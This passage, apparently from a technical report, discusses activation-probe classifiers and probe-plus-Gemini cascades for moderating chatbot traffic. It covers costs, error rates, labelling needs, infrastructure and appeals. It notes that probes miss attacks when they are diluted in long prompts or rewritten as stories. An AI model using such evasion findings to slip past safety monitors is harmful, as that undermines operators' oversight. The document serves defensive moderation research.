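| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
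| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Averaging almost completely diluted the attacks in long prompts. Learned attention helped little, because small weights on 900,000 harmless tokens still add up. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Training an attention-pooled probe on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute.

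The selected probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than asking Gemini and about as accurate overall on the researchers' weighted measure. However, it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary requests would mean 7,000 wrong flags per million messages, which is too many for automatic blocking in most services.

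Their cascade accepts the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and forwards the remaining requests to Gemini. Forwarding about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error are wide. The researchers also report a cascade that beats Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. This second cascade presumably forwards fewer or shorter requests, since forwarding 8% of requests of similar length would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all to Gemini. An appendix puts the forwarded share at about 3%.

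### Harassment and violence in live systems

There seems to be no published account of a deployed probe aimed specifically at harassment or violence. Anthropic's probe screens for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google's screens for help with cyberattacks. The *SingProbe Technical Report* lists Alibaba's Kelp as an industrial system that uses hidden states, but gives no figures from Kelp's live use.

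SingProbe comes closest to ordinary moderation. It sorts requests into seven kinds of risk, such as sexual content, real-world crime and unethical behaviour, but has no separate category for harassment or violence. On eight public benchmarks of replies, its best version averaged an F1 of 87.3, compared with 86.0 for the best separate guard. Its developers also trained two other probes on the same data. One used the loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++* and scored 86.5, while the other weighted all tokens equally and scored 85.4. The weighted loss also made the probe better at locating harm within a reply, raising AUROC from 0.923 to 0.948. Anthropic's training method therefore seems to work for general safety categories as well as for weapons.

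SingProbe has low overhead, but to classify a request in these tests, its developers let the chatbot write up to 512 tokens and averaged the request scores over the reply. A system that worked this way couldn't block the request before the chatbot started answering.

The compute savings should carry over to detecting harassment in a chatbot, but the thresholds would have to change. If harassment made up 0.55% of traffic, as in Markov and colleagues' sample, a system that refuses 0.05% of exchanges, as Anthropic's does, could catch at most an eleventh of it. Forwarding 5.5% of traffic to the second stage would be enough to include all the harassment, but that stage would have to confirm far more cases, and many would be borderline because people disagree more about insults and jokes than about instructions for making nerve gas.

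### Labels, access and appeals

Computation may be the least demanding part of building a probe. Training SIREN on Qwen3-4B took six hours on one graphics processor, but it required 236,528 labelled examples. A team can start with far fewer, especially if some come from its own service. McKenzie and colleagues raised their average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled conversations from the target setting to about 8,000 synthetic ones, and to above 0.97 by adding 256.

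A new model usually requires a new probe, and SingProbe's developers made a separate version for each of 29 models. At the speed assumed earlier, an eight-billion-parameter model would take about an hour to recompute the hidden states for 100,000 messages of 300 tokens. Storing every token's hidden state would take about 250 gigabytes for one layer and eight terabytes for 32. This may be why Kramár and colleagues, who use one layer, recommend saving hidden states to disk, while Cunningham and colleagues, who use every layer, recompute the states during training. Choosing new thresholds and repeating the tests for each language and category will usually take longer than recomputing or storing the hidden states.

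A company that uses a chatbot through another firm's service generally can't see the chatbot's hidden states, so it can't attach a probe. Chen gives this as one reason to prefer a separate classifier. Another is that a probe can't screen a request until the chatbot has read it. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes a compromise that estimates risk from the probabilities a chatbot assigns to possible next tokens. This doesn't require hidden states, but the operator still needs access to those probabilities.

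Operators who do have access must modify the software that runs the model. According to *PGuard*, the software must capture the same hidden states that the probe was trained on, store a running state for every conversation, update that state even at tokens where the system reports no score, and return the scores alongside the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in this kind of infrastructure could let attacks through even when the classifier worked.

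A probe produces a score but no explanation. Someone whose post is removed may want to know which rule it broke, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons. An operator can show which tokens scored highest, but highlighting a slur doesn't explain why the platform treated a quotation as abuse. Using a separate probe for each category would at least identify the rule.

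A cascade makes it practical to explain decisions, because a guard model has to write explanations only for the few messages that get flagged. But the explanation may not give the actual reason for the decision. In a system like Anthropic's, where the probe contributes more than half of the final score, a message could be blocked mainly because of the probe while the guard's explanation gives a different, plausible reason. Appeals would be safer if a person or a second model judged the message again against the written rule, without seeing the probe's score.
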